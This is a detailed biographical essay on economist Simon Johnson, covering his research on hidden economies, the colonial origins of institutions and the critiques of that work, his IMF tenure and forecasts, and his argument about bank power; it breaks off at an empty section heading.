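# Simon Johnson: from IMF chief economist to Nobel laureate and the economics of AI

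## Education and early work on post-communist economies

Simon Johnson, born in Sheffield in 1963, is a British-American economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Sloan School of Management. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund in 2007–2008 and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In June 2026 the British government named him chair of its new AI Economics Institute. His early work on countries coming out of communism helps explain how he came to study colonial history, bank regulation and artificial intelligence.

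### Sheffield, Oxford and MIT

Johnson's father's family made screws in Sheffield for a hundred years, and his mother's father, a metallurgist, ran one of the city's largest steel mills. The family's businesses more or less collapsed in the 1980s, which Johnson blames partly on the Margaret Thatcher government's macroeconomic policy. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Simon Johnson* (2024), he says this taught him the importance of economics and made him think about "what you can build and then what you can destroy". Johnson told Times Higher Education in *Nobel economist Simon Johnson* (2024) that his father's workshop, which employed eight people, left him very aware of how hard it is to make a living.

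Johnson entered Corpus Christi College, Oxford, in 1981 to study History and Economics. His tutor, Andrew Glyn, was a Marxist. In 2024, four decades later, Johnson recalled that Glyn taught neoclassical economics, the standard theory of how people and firms respond to prices, as a set of tools and did not press his own politics on his students. Johnson, who says he has never been a Marxist, credited Glyn with giving him the habit of asking "who has what power to do what", where that power came from, and how it has shaped policy and technology. His doctoral topic was fairly conventional, but the question recurs in nearly everything he wrote afterward.

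On Glyn's advice he switched to Philosophy, Politics and Economics (PPE), which let him take more economics papers. He took no philosophy, according to Cherwell's *2024 Nobel Laureate Simon Johnson reflects on his Oxford experience* (2024), which is presumably why some biographies, including the ECB's *Simon Johnson*, call the degree "economics and politics". He graduated with a first in 1984. Glyn told him to go to America for a doctorate.

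Johnson chose the University of Manchester's MA in economics for its teaching on development in low-income countries, and passed with distinction. The university's *Simon Johnson* dates his studies there to 1984–85; biographies that give 1986 probably mean the year he received the degree. He then went to MIT on a full scholarship, where he struggled to keep up in a class of 25 that included applied mathematicians and engineers. He worked on inflation under Rudiger Dornbusch, a leading international macroeconomist, and finished in 1989 with a thesis called *Inflation, Intermediation, and Economic Activity*.

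### A puzzle for standard macroeconomics

Communist governments fell across eastern Europe that year, and the new governments soon needed people who understood inflation. Johnson held a fellowship at Harvard from 1989 to 1991 and then taught at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business until 1997. His job at Duke included setting up a management training centre in St Petersburg, and he also ran research projects in Poland and Ukraine.

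The usual advice to these countries was to stabilise by holding down the money supply and the budget deficit until inflation fell, to free prices, and to privatise. Growth was expected to follow, and in Poland it did. Russia took longer to bring inflation down. By early 1997 its annual rate was below 20 percent, not far from Poland's, but its economy was still doing much worse. Official Russian output fell by another 4.9 percent in 1996.

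Johnson told Nobel Prize Outreach that macroeconomic policy had not worked as expected because other problems "kept coming up", especially corruption and the underground economy, and that these did not look like one-off problems. He describes them as things economists now call institutions, the formal and informal rules that govern economic and political life, such as property rights, courts and limits on rulers. For example, if every shopkeeper in a town knows what bribe the fire inspector expects, that is an informal rule, and it may govern the shop more closely than the commercial code does.

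### Estimating the hidden economy from electricity

*The Unofficial Economy in Transition* (Johnson, Kaufmann and Shleifer, 1997) starts with a firm deciding whether to operate legally. In the official economy, the firm pays a share *t* of its output in taxes and gets public goods of quality *Q*, chiefly police and courts that enforce contracts. Underground, it pays a share *s* to a protection racket, which the three economists call the mafia, and gets private protection of quality *R*. Better protection makes workers more productive, so the firm stays official if (1 − *t*)*Q* exceeds (1 − *s*)*R*.

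*Q* depends on tax revenue. When a firm goes underground, revenue falls, the courts and police get worse, and other firms have more reason to follow. The reverse can also happen, with returning firms paying for better courts that attract more firms. An economy therefore tends towards one of two stable states, either mostly official with a solvent government or mostly underground with a nearly bankrupt one, and a small initial difference can decide which. In this account, bribes and arbitrary regulation do more damage than taxes because they drive firms out without raising money for the courts.

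To test the idea, the three needed a figure for output that firms conceal from the statistical office. They used a method from Kaufmann and Kaliberda, which relies on the fact that a hidden workshop still uses power. For Russia the calculation goes like this:

1. Set total output in 1989 at 100. Earlier studies put the hidden share in the Soviet republics at 12 percent, so official output starts at 88 and hidden output at 12.
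2. By 1995 official output had dropped to 49.1 percent of its 1989 level, and 88 × 0.491 is about 43.
3. Use electricity to estimate total output. Around the world the two move roughly one for one in the short run. For the less reformed Soviet republics, where power was cheap and firms used it wastefully, the study assumes that a 1 percent fall in output cuts electricity use by only 0.87 percent. Russian electricity use fell by about 21 percent over 1991–95, which implies a fall in output of about 24 percent. The study's own estimate for total output in 1995 is around 75.
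4. Subtract. Hidden output is 75 − 43 = 32, or about 42 percent of the total.

So Russia's economy had shrunk by a quarter, where official statistics showed it shrinking by half, and hidden production had more than doubled.

Johnson and colleagues could estimate the hidden share of the economy for 17 of the 25 transition countries. Between 1989 and 1995, the average rose from 16.6 to 19.0 percent in eastern Europe and from 12.0 to 34.4 percent in the former Soviet republics. Ukraine's share rose by 36.9 percentage points, while Poland's fell by about 3. The hidden share was larger where experts rated taxes as less fair, corruption as worse and the law as weaker. Each extra point on a ten-point index of legal safeguards was associated with a hidden share 6.3 percentage points lower. Public finances were consistent with this pattern. Russian government spending fell from 60.5 percent of official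 output in 1992 to 31.9 percent in 1995, while Poland's was still 47.5 percent in 1994.

Belarus and Uzbekistan did not fit the pattern at all. Both had unfair taxes and poor courts but very little hidden activity. The study attributes this to governments repressive enough to stop firms from going underground, and it leaves both countries out of the regressions. That explanation may well be right about Belarus, but Marshall Goldman, a Soviet specialist whose comments appeared alongside the paper, pointed out that Uzbekistan had long been a centre of unofficial trading and suspected that the data were wrong.

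The electricity figures assume a known starting share and a stable link between power use and output, and the second assumption matters more. If a fifth of Russian output was already hidden in 1989, the calculation above gives 48 percent for 1995 instead of 42. But if factories kept the lights and heating on while production collapsed, a 1 percent fall in output might have cut electricity use by only half a percent. Total output would then have fallen by about 41 percent, and the hidden share would be near 27 percent. Hanousek and Palda (2004), in *Mission Implausible III*, argue that such relationships change too quickly in transition economies for these methods to work, and Feige and Urban re-examined the electricity estimates for this sensitivity to starting values and specification.

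The three economists rightly argue that pure noise would not correlate so closely with measures of corruption and law, but the error need not be random. Slow reformers also kept electricity cheap (in 1994 industry paid 1.4 US cents per kilowatt hour in Ukraine and 5.6 in the Czech Republic), and the method would count some of the resulting waste as hidden production. The 0.87 is meant to correct for this. The economists reran their regressions with a one-for-one link and found no notable difference, but that change makes the Soviet hidden economies look larger, so it does not address the worry that the estimates are already too large. A separate survey of firms by Kaufmann supports the method better. It found that about half of Ukrainian value added went unreported, which is close to the electricity-based estimate.

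Goldman thought a simpler variable, the number of years a country had spent under communism, might predict growth as well or better. Eastern Europe had spent at most 45 years under it, and people there still remembered how markets worked, while most of the Soviet Union had spent 70 or more. The paper's own results are consistent with this explanation, because the link between institutions and total output, including hidden production, disappears once the regressions control for whether a country had belonged to the Soviet Union. Johnson and his colleagues conceded that they could not separate "bad history, bad policies, or bad luck". The economist Martin Weitzman, the other commentator, was inclined to believe the story because it matched what he already thought, but said that the regressions did not convincingly establish causality. That seems fair. The study made a good case that reducing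 inflation was not sufficient for growth, but a much weaker one that bad institutions were the reason.

### Investor protection and the Asian crisis

Johnson moved to MIT Sloan in 1997. In The Tech's *Meet Simon Johnson, 2024 Winner of Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), he recalls realising that deep knowledge of a few post-communist countries would not win him tenure at a top university, so he needed to work on something more general. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, in which currencies and stock markets fell steeply, gave him the chance. He spent time on the ground working out how countries such as Indonesia and South Korea might recover.

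In *Corporate governance in the Asian financial crisis*, Johnson, Boone and colleagues (2000) studied how far currencies and share prices fell in the emerging markets open to foreign capital, all of which the crisis affected. Measures of corporate governance, meaning the rules that restrain the people who run a company, explained the size of the falls better than the macroeconomic measures economists usually use, such as trade deficits and currency reserves. This was especially true of how effectively a country protected minority shareholders, who own part of a company without controlling it.

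The working-paper version, Johnson, Boone and colleagues (1999), offers a possible mechanism, which is that where governance is weak, managers steal more when prospects worsen. To take an invented example, a manager owns 30 percent of a firm and can secretly divert a dollar of its money to himself at a cost of 70 cents in concealment and legal risk, which nets him 30 cents. In good times, a dollar left in the firm grows to $1.20 and his share is worth 36 cents, so he leaves it there. In a slump, the dollar shrinks to 90 cents and his share is worth 27 cents, so he takes it. If stronger courts raised the cost of diversion to 90 cents, he would net only 10 cents and would leave the dollar in the firm even in a slump. Investors who foresee this will sell more heavily in a country with weak courts than in one with strong courts, even if the economic shock is the same in both.

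This is relevant to how severe the crisis was in each country, but it does not explain why investors fled in 1997, since shareholder protection was presumably no better during the boom. As in the post-communist study, countries that protect shareholders badly also tend to differ from others in many other ways.

Comparing firms avoids part of that problem. In *A cross-firm analysis of the impact of corporate governance*, Mitton (2002) found that share prices held up significantly better during the crisis at firms with signs of good disclosure, such as a major international auditor, and at firms with more concentrated outside ownership. Firms could apparently compensate for some of the law's shortcomings.

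Johnson and Mitton then studied political favours in Malaysia, where the evidence is more mixed. *Cronyism and capital controls* (2002) estimates that politically connected firms lost $60 billion in market value between July 1997 and August 1998, and attributes roughly 9 percent of that loss, over $5 billion, to a fall in the expected value of government subsidies. In September 1998 the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed his deputy and imposed controls on capital leaving the country. The firms that gained were mainly those with strong ties to Mahathir.

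MIT gave Johnson tenure in 2002, thirteen years after his PhD and about twice the usual wait. In 2004 he became the Kurtz Professor of Entrepreneurship, a post he still holds. By then, a conversation with Acemoglu after a seminar had led him to study the history of European empires and to try again to answer Weitzman's question of how to show that institutions cause prosperity rather than merely accompany it.

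## The colonial origins research and the 2024 Nobel prize

When Johnson had that conversation, at the end of the 1990s, Acemoglu and the political economist James Robinson were already studying why Europeans had governed some colonies so differently from others, and whether a single historical explanation would hold up statistically. Johnson told Nobel Prize Outreach that his first thought was that this sounded really difficult, and his second was to say yes. The question was Acemoglu and Robinson's, and Johnson said of his own part, "I know a good idea when it slaps me in the face." He brought a liking for data and what he had seen of corruption in eastern Europe.

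The three economists needed death records to estimate how dangerous each colony had been for Europeans. They used the books of Philip Curtin, a historian who had spent decades studying European armies' records of soldiers who died of disease overseas, along with some other sources. Johnson recalls getting up at five, and later at four, in the morning for years to work on this research. He did not yet have tenure, and he told The Tech that some people thought the idea was crazy.

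### From death rates to institutions

Weitzman's question about causality was hard to answer because rich countries can afford better courts, some other factor may produce both wealth and good institutions, and experts may rate rich countries' institutions too generously. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson addressed these problems with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a government drew lots to decide which towns got a courthouse. If the winning towns generally grew richer than the losers, the courthouses would be the likely reason, because the draw could not have affected incomes in any other way. Colonial institutions were not assigned by lot, so the three economists proposed using settler death rates as a substitute.

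They begin by arguing that disease strongly influenced where Europeans settled. Each year, about 15 of every 1,000 soldiers stationed in Britain died, compared with fewer than 9 in New Zealand, 130 in Jamaica and 483 in Sierra Leone. Europeans did not understand malaria or yellow fever, but newspapers reported the death rates and people acted on them. A British committee looking for a new place to send convicts rejected an island up the Gambia River because it thought the death rate too high even for convicts, and chose Australia instead.

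Settlement then shaped institutions. In Australia, most early settlers were ex-convicts, and they demanded jury trials, elections and freedom from arbitrary arrest until the British government gave way. Where few Europeans could live, colonial powers set up states mainly to extract wealth. In the Belgian Congo, taxes on Africans approached 60 percent of their income in the 1920s and 1930s. In *Nobel Lecture*, Johnson (2025) calls institutions inclusive if they give strong economic and political rights to the vast majority of people, and extractive if they concentrate power and opportunity in the hands of a few. He adds that the settler colonies were inclusive mainly for settlers, and that Indigenous people there typically fared no better than under extractive rule.

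These institutions lasted after the empires ended. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this is partly because courts and limits on government are expensive to build, so a new ruling group that inherits neither has little reason to pay for them. If the group is small, each member also gets a larger share of what it extracts. Guatemala, which became independent in the nineteenth century, used forced labour to grow coffee until 1945.

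Finally, death rates can serve as an instrument only if they affect income today solely through institutions. This would fail if the diseases that killed settlers also kept local people poor. The authors argue that these diseases mostly did not, because adults who had grown up with malaria and yellow fever were usually immune. In Bengal and Madras, 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British troops died each year. Among local troops serving with the same army, the rates were 11 and 13 per 1,000, slightly below the rate for British soldiers in Britain.

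### The estimates

The main test covers 64 former colonies and uses two equations:

log(income) = μ + α × R + controls + error

R = ζ + β × log(M) + controls + error

Income is GDP per head in 1995, and M is the settler death rate. R is a score from 0 to 10 for how well a country protects investors against expropriation. The scores come from the firm Political Risk Services and are averaged over 1985–95. The economists want to estimate α, the effect of one more point of R on log income. They use the second equation to predict each country's R from its death rate, then estimate the first equation with the predicted R instead of the actual one. This excludes any effect that income had on institutions.

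Without controls, α is a ratio of two slopes. When the log death rate rises by one, R falls by 0.61 and log income falls by about 0.57. If death rates affect income only through R, then the fall in R caused the whole fall in log income, so α is 0.57 / 0.61, or about 0.93. The published figure is 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16. An ordinary regression of income on R gives only 0.52. The authors attribute the difference mainly to noise in R, which pulls that estimate towards zero.

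They illustrate the result with Nigeria, which scores 5.6, and Chile, which scores 7.8. Multiplying the 2.2-point gap by 0.94 gives about 2.07 in logs, so the difference in institutions alone would make Chile nearly 8 times as rich as Nigeria. Chile was actually about 12.5 times as rich. They report these differences as 7-fold and over 11-fold because they count increases rather than ratios. They call their figure an upper bound, since part of the difference in scores may be noise.

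The size of the effect depends a good deal on whether the sample includes Africa. Dropping the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand raises α to 1.28, but dropping the African countries lowers it to 0.58. At that value, the difference in institutions would make Chile only 3.6 times as rich as Nigeria. Within Africa, the effect is not statistically significant with this measure of institutions.

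Acemoglu and colleagues also give averages for four groups of countries, sorted by death rate. The table converts the countries' log incomes into dollars. "Limits on rulers" is a score from 1 to 7 for how tightly other bodies constrain the head of government.

| Deaths per 1,000 a year | European share of population, 1900 | Limits on rulers at independence | Limits on rulers, 1990 | Protection of investors (R) | Typical income, 1995 |
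|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65.4 | 32% | 4.8 | 5.3 | 7.9 | $7,300 |
| 65.4 to 78.1 | 26% | 2.4 | 5.1 | 6.5 | $4,400 |
| 78.1 to 280 | 8% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | $2,300 |
| 280 or more | 0.5% | 3.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | $1,300 |

Settlement and income both fall steadily as death rates rise, as the theory predicts. The evidence that institutions lasted is weaker. At independence, the countries with the highest death rates limited their rulers more than the mostly Latin American countries in the second row, but by 1990 they limited them much less. This may be partly because most of Latin America became independent more than a century before most of Africa. Johnson now accepts that it is "too strong to say that early institutions have persisted". He prefers the term path dependence, meaning that early choices have long-lasting effects even though many details change.

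### Reversal of Fortune

In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson compared countries' incomes today with their prosperity in 1500. Nobody has GDP figures for 1500, so they used population density and the share of people living in towns, reasoning that only a productive economy can support many people or large towns. Among the places Europeans later colonised, those that were relatively rich in 1500 are now relatively poor.

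Johnson uses India and the United States as his example. North America had hardly any towns before 1800, while India was a major producer of textiles, ceramics and metal goods. Britain's mechanised cotton mills then put Indian village artisans out of business, and the urban share of India's population fell from around 10 percent in 1800 to under 9 percent in 1850. By then the United States was far more urban than India.

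This is evidence against a purely geographic explanation, because latitude, climate and coastline have barely changed since 1500. If they determined prosperity, the places that were rich then should have stayed rich. The three economists argue that colonisation reversed the pattern of institutions. Europeans had more to gain from extraction where there were many people to tax and put to work, and were more likely to settle where there were few. The difference in institutions mattered most from the nineteenth century, when countries with inclusive institutions were quicker to adopt industrial technology.

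The finding is strong evidence against the idea that some places are inherently bad sites for an economy. It is weaker evidence against theories in which the effects of geography change with technology, although Johnson reports that he and his co-authors tested several of these and found no statistical support for them. The finding also concerns places rather than peoples, and most Americans in 1850 were not descended from the people who lived in America in 1500, so something else the settlers brought might explain the reversal.

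### Institutions or education

In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues disputed the claim that settlement mattered because of the institutions it produced, since settlers also brought human capital, meaning their education and skills. If human capital made the settler colonies rich, settler death rates affect income by a route other than institutions and are not a valid instrument for them. They think growth and education generally come first and better institutions follow. They also doubt that the usual scores measure institutions, because a dictator who happens to leave investors alone can score as well on expropriation risk as a government restrained by courts.

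Johnson replies that the best-educated Europeans went to the extractive colonies, as administrators and merchants, while many early settlers in America and Australia were indentured servants or convicts who were not fully literate. The 2001 regressions also show no significant effect of the share of the population with European ancestry once they include institutions. In *Institutions, Human Capital and Development* (2014), Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson used historical differences, including where Protestant missionaries had worked, to estimate the effects of schooling and institutions together. The effect of institutions persisted, while the effect of schooling shrank to about the size found in studies of individual workers.

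The point about convicts is a good answer to the claim that settlers arrived with more education, but a weaker one to the possibility that they built more schools once there. Johnson thinks mass schooling was itself a product of inclusive institutions. That is plausible, but if schools and institutions developed together, a comparison of a few dozen countries is unlikely to separate their effects.

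### Disease and geography today

The economists John McArthur and Jeffrey Sachs accepted that institutions matter but argued that disease and climate do too. If so, settler death rates partly reflect conditions that still hold countries back. In response, Acemoglu and colleagues added the current prevalence of malaria to their regressions. The effect of institutions, α, fell from 0.94 to 0.69, and malaria was not significant. When they used infant mortality instead, α fell to 0.55 and infant mortality was marginally significant. They consider both figures underestimates, because badly governed countries are the ones that fail to eradicate malaria. They also used yellow fever alone as the instrument, and α was 0.91. Medicine has mostly eliminated yellow fever, so it can hardly be lowering incomes now.

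Johnson adds evidence from the twentieth century. From the 1940s, new drugs, vaccines and public health measures spread to poor countries, and by 1980 much of the gap in life expectancy had closed, but the gap in incomes had not.

Present-day disease therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the pattern. Past disease is harder to rule out. Adults in West Africa were immune to malaria because they had survived it as children, but many children died of it. The death rates of local soldiers do not include those childhood deaths or show whether centuries of childhood illness held back towns and trade. The yellow fever test does not settle this either, since yellow fever and malaria were common in many of the same places.

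### The dispute over the death rates

The longest argument has been about whether the death rates are good enough to show a link from disease to institutions. Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, pointed out that only 28 of the 64 countries have a death rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson gave the other 36 rates from places they judged similar. The rates for Mali and six other countries, some as far away as Angola and Uganda, came from French campaigns in western Mali. Mali's rate of 2,940 per 1,000 comes from a two-month yellow fever epidemic, multiplied by six to get an annual figure. (The rate can exceed 1,000 because it is calculated as if the army replaced each soldier who died.) For 16 Latin American countries, they used a rate based on 19 deaths among bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the death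 rate of a French army in Mexico.

Albouy also objected to mixing death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and died of disease more often. The data use barracks rates for the United States and Canada but campaign rates for many poorer countries, which exaggerates how much deadlier the poorer countries were.

When Albouy dropped the 36 borrowed rates and adjusted for the source of the others, β shrank from −0.61 to −0.35 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Since α is the income slope divided by β, if β might be zero, α could be almost anything. Once he added further controls such as latitude, the data could not rule out any value of α.

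Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, agreed that some of the highest death rates might be too high. Their results became stronger when they capped the rates at 250 per 1,000, the maximum that the leading military statistician of the mid-nineteenth century had given for the unhealthiest places. They called it arbitrary to discard almost 60 percent of the sample when other evidence about those places exists. They attributed the weak results in the remaining 28 countries largely to Gambia, which had a very high death rate but an unusually good score for institutions. The relationship held even in that small sample when they capped the rates or excluded Gambia. They also said that colonial soldiers did much the same things on campaign as at other times, and that Albouy had coded the difference inconsistently.

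Albouy considered the cap ad hoc and noted that it removes much of the variation within Africa. Auer (2007), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, had tried to overcome the problem of poor records by predicting death rates from a geographic model of disease. The model predicted the recorded rates, which suggests that the records contain real information. However, relying on geography makes it more important to show that geography has no effect of its own.

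Everyone in this dispute accepts the broad pattern. Albouy writes that West Africa and the Caribbean were clearly unhealthy for Europeans, but he distrusts the differences between neighbouring countries. If only the broad pattern is reliable, the study in effect compares a handful of regions rather than 64 countries, and regions also differ in climate, religion and much else. The cap is a sensible way to deal with figures like Mali's, but it does not solve this problem.

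### New estimates since the prize

Johnson re-ran the regressions for his Nobel lecture, which he gave in December 2024 and published in revised form in June 2025. He used the capped death rates, with figures from British life insurers for parts of South America, and a different index of institutions. The estimated effect of a one-point increase in this index was 1.07 using 1995 incomes and 1.03 using 2023 incomes. He estimates that institutions explain between 50 and 70 percent of income differences. In the 2000 working-paper version of *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had put the share at about three-quarters.

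The similarity of the two estimates is less informative than it looks, because the gaps between rich and poor former colonies have changed little since 1995. Any lasting cause, including geography, would give similar results in both years. Newer income figures are also no check on the accuracy of the old death rates.

One new result makes the claim that institutions account for most of Africa's poverty look less secure. In the 2001 estimates, African countries were not significantly poorer than others once the regressions included institutions, and the authors concluded that Africa was poor mostly because its institutions were worse. In the new estimates, the difference is significant. A former colony in Africa had about 42 percent of the 2023 income of one in the Americas with the same score for institutions. The gap also appears when Johnson uses incomes from 1995, so it probably comes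 from the new index or the new death rates rather than from later events.

### The award

On 14 October 2024, Johnson, Acemoglu and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics, shared equally, "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity". Nobel Prize Outreach says they demonstrated a relationship between institutions and prosperity by examining the systems that European colonisers introduced. This is a more cautious claim than the causal one they made in 2001, and the evidence supports it better.

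The award also recognised their theoretical work on why institutions last and how they change. They argue that people who do well under existing rules usually have the power to defend them, until trade or technology enriches somebody else. Johnson's example is the growth of Atlantic trade, which made British merchants rich. A king with unlimited power could have seized their wealth, so they pressed for political representation.

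Johnson caught COVID a few days after the announcement and told The Tech that he took it as a message not to get carried away. He planned to continue the same research, and he sees "a straight line" from the prize-winning work to *Power and Progress*, his 2023 book with Acemoglu about technology. He said the prize far exceeded his expectations, but he had already achieved his main ambition. Years earlier he had told a friend that his "mad" goal was to end his career as chief economist of the IMF. He got the job at 44 and describes everything since as "kind of icing on the cake".

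## IMF chief economist and critic of the largest banks

The International Monetary Fund lends to governments that can no longer borrow elsewhere and monitors its members' economies for signs of trouble. Its chief economist, formally the Economic Counsellor and Director of Research, advises the managing director and leads about a hundred economists. The chief economist also presents the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main forecast of the world economy, published twice a year with updates in between.

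Johnson had worked in the department as an assistant director from 2004 to 2006 under Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist. Rajan resigned in January 2007, and on 28 February the IMF (2007) announced that its managing director, Rodrigo de Rato, was proposing Johnson as Rajan's successor. In an IMF profile, Johnson called the post the only job better than the one he had at MIT. He started on 26 March 2007. On 5 May 2008 the IMF (2008) announced that he would return to MIT to have more time for research and teaching. He left at the end of August, two weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and the financial crisis became a worldwide panic.

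### Forecasts before the crash

Johnson had been in the job for 16 days when he presented his first *World Economic Outlook*. American house prices were already falling, and borrowers with poor credit were defaulting on their mortgages. According to the IMF's *Transcript of the World Economic Outlook Press Conference* (2007), he called this "a mild sneeze thus far" that was unlikely to spread. He did not think the credit cycle had turned, or that "the financial tail is about to wag the economic dog".

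He also said it made little sense to think that globalization benefited only a few countries, or only certain groups within them, given how successful the world economy had been for two decades. He pointed out that real pay per worker had risen in rich countries. But he thought the critics were right that governments needed to deal better with how global competition affects who gets what, and he warned that protectionism could otherwise return and undo the gains. He treated distribution here mainly as a threat to a successful system, whereas it is much more central to his later work on technology.

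By January 2008 the losses had spread through the banks. The table compares the world growth forecasts that Johnson presented with later IMF figures.

| Date of forecast | Year forecast | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | 2007 | 4.9% | about 5% |
| January 2008 | 2008 | 4.1% | about 3% |
| April 2008 | 2008 | 3.7% | about 3% |
| July 2008 | 2008 | 4.1% | about 3% |
| July 2008 | 2009 | 3.9% | −0.6% |

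The figures for 2008 and 2009 come from the 2010 editions of the *World Economic Outlook*, which weight countries in the same way as the 2008 forecasts. The first row compares figures with different weights, because the IMF changed its weights in December 2007, giving less to fast-growing China and India. On the old weights, growth in 2007 would have been even higher. The April 2007 forecast was slightly too pessimistic about growth that year, but Johnson misjudged the danger building up in the banks that spring.

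Of the five forecasts, the one from April 2008 best predicted what followed. *IMF Predicts Slower World Growth Amid Serious Market Crisis* (Lall, 2008) reports that the forecast gave a 25 percent chance of world growth of 3 percent or less in 2008 and 2009, which the IMF counted as a global recession. Johnson warned that strains in financial markets could reinforce one another in "a negative spiral", and something like this happened five months later.

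In July, however, the IMF raised its forecast for 2008 again. Johnson explained that the damage was taking effect more slowly than expected and that growth early in the year had been surprisingly good. In the *Transcript of a Press Briefing on the World Economic Outlook Update* (2008), he still called financial conditions very fragile and thought the risk of a global recession was roughly unchanged. But oil and food prices had jumped, and he now made heading off inflation the top policy priority. He advised many emerging economies to raise interest rates appreciably. That advice looks poor in hindsight, since demand and commodity prices were both about to collapse. He gave African governments better advice, telling them not to budget as though high commodity prices would last.

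### What the IMF missed

In 2011 the IMF's own Independent Evaluation Office, which works at arm's length from its board, published *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a severe review of the years 2004 to 2007. The review found that the IMF had mostly failed to identify the risks and warn its members, though it did not fault the IMF for failing to predict the date or size of the crash. The IMF had praised light regulation in the United States and Britain. It had even encouraged Germany and Canada to make their banks more innovative and profitable by removing some of the features that later helped protect them.

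The evaluators blamed groupthink and "intellectual capture", meaning that IMF economists were too impressed by the expertise of the American and British authorities to challenge them. The economists' favourite models included very little finance. Departments did not share what they knew, and several senior staff said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Since 2001 the IMF had regularly checked which emerging markets were vulnerable to a crisis, but had not done the same for rich countries. When staff later built a version for rich countries and applied it to data from 2006, the United States, Britain and Iceland were rated as high risks. The staff already knew what had happened when they designed it, so this was an easy test to pass, but the IMF could have tried such an exercise before the crisis.

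Rajan did warn of the danger in August 2005, when he told a Federal Reserve conference that financial innovation might be making a severe crisis more likely, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The evaluators found that his speech had no effect on the IMF's work programme or its main publications. Johnson was one of Rajan's assistant directors at the time of the speech.

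Johnson's responsibility was limited because he was chief economist for only the last nine months of the period. The IMF's country teams reviewed the American economy, and a separate department wrote its report on financial stability. His predecessors' staff must have drafted most of the April 2007 *Outlook* before he arrived, but he presented it without apparent reservations, and its optimism is among the evaluators' main examples. He was more clearly responsible for the 2008 forecasts, though few official forecasters did better. In July 2008 he sounded more worried than the IMF's management, which was saying that the United States had avoided a hard landing. But although he specialized in financial crises and had the IMF's most prominent platform for 17 months, he did not use it to say that large American banks might fail.

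The evaluators also found that the IMF had not noticed how much the United States and Britain resembled countries that had been through earlier crises. Johnson made that comparison as soon as he was free to. He had studied some of those countries, including the Asian economies where weak shareholder protection went with steeper market falls.

### The financial oligarchy

Back at MIT, Johnson started a blog, The Baseline Scenario, with two colleagues, including James Kwak, a former software entrepreneur then studying at Yale Law School. Johnson and Kwak wrote an article for The Atlantic, *The Quiet Coup* (2009), which Kwak announced on 26 March 2009 in a blog post that used its working title, *What the IMF Would Tell the United States, If It Could* (Kwak, 2009). A year later, they expanded the argument into a book, *13 Bankers*.

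Johnson writes that crises in emerging markets looked "depressingly similar" from inside the IMF. A small group of oligarchs borrows too much in good times, expecting friends in government to cover the losses. When the crash comes, the government does help them, usually at the expense of ordinary people, and the economy recovers only once some oligarchs lose out. He argues that the United States was in the same position in 2009, with bankers as the oligarchs.

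Johnson starts his argument with the growth of finance. Between 1973 and 1985, financial firms never earned more than 16 percent of American corporate profits, but in the 2000s their share reached 41 percent. Pay in finance was close to the private-sector average until 1982, but by 2007 it was 81 percent higher. The industry also became more concentrated. In *Testimony submitted to the Senate Banking Committee*, Johnson (2010) calculated that the six largest banks had assets worth 17 percent of GDP in the mid-1990s, 55 percent in 2006 and 63 percent after the crisis.

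This wealth brought political influence, partly through campaign contributions and partly through people moving between Wall Street and Washington, such as Robert Rubin and Henry Paulson, who both ran Goldman Sachs before becoming Treasury secretary. Johnson thinks officials' belief that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country mattered more than either, and meant that bankers seldom needed to buy favours. He remembers a meeting of senior policymakers from rich countries in early 2008 at which the chair said, to general approval, that the best training for a central bank governor was to work as an investment banker first.

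Congress then repealed the Depression-era separation of commercial and investment banking and banned regulation of credit-default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default. Regulators allowed investment banks to borrow more, and an international agreement let banks measure their own riskiness.

When the bets failed, the government rescued the largest firms rather than let them collapse, which confirmed that they were too big to fail. Lenders to such a bank can expect repayment even if it has made terrible decisions, so it borrows more cheaply. In a speech reported in American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*, Senator Sherrod Brown put the advantage over regional banks at 0.8 percentage points. On a trillion dollars of debt, that would save a bank $8 billion a year, which helps it grow even larger. Its managers also have a reason to take more risk, because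 shareholders keep the profits in good years while taxpayers bear much of the loss in a bad one.

The banks' growth and their rescues are well documented, but it is much harder to show that the banks' influence explains the deregulation. If officials trusted the banks because bankers had persuaded them to, Johnson is right to call it capture. But most economists also trusted the banks after two decades of fairly steady growth, and the policies might have been much the same with weaker lobbying. The Evaluation Office's findings fit both accounts. IMF economists held the same beliefs as officials in Washington without taking campaign money. This supports Johnson's claim that ideas mattered more than payments, but makes it less clear that the ideas depended on Wall Street's wealth.

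In 2009 he proposed the remedy he thought the IMF would give any other country. The government would inspect the banks and give those that could not survive a severe recession 30 days to admit their losses and raise private money. It would take over any that failed, wipe out the shareholders, move the bad assets to a separate agency and sell the rest, preferably in medium-sized pieces. The clean-up might cost close to $1.5 trillion. He feared that without it the United States might stagnate for years, as Japan had, or fall into a slump worse than the Great Depression.

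The government did not take over the largest banks, and the economy recovered anyway, though slowly. By September, Johnson (2009), in *Economic Recovery And The Coming Financial Crisis*, accepted that confidence and growth were returning, but argued that the underlying problems of "super-sized finance" had become worse. Officials argued that the banks had repaid their support with interest, but in further Senate testimony, Johnson (2014) objected that this ignored how much risk the public had taken on. His objection to the accounting is reasonable, but it does not justify the prediction that recovery depended on breaking the bankers' power.

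### A limit on the size of banks

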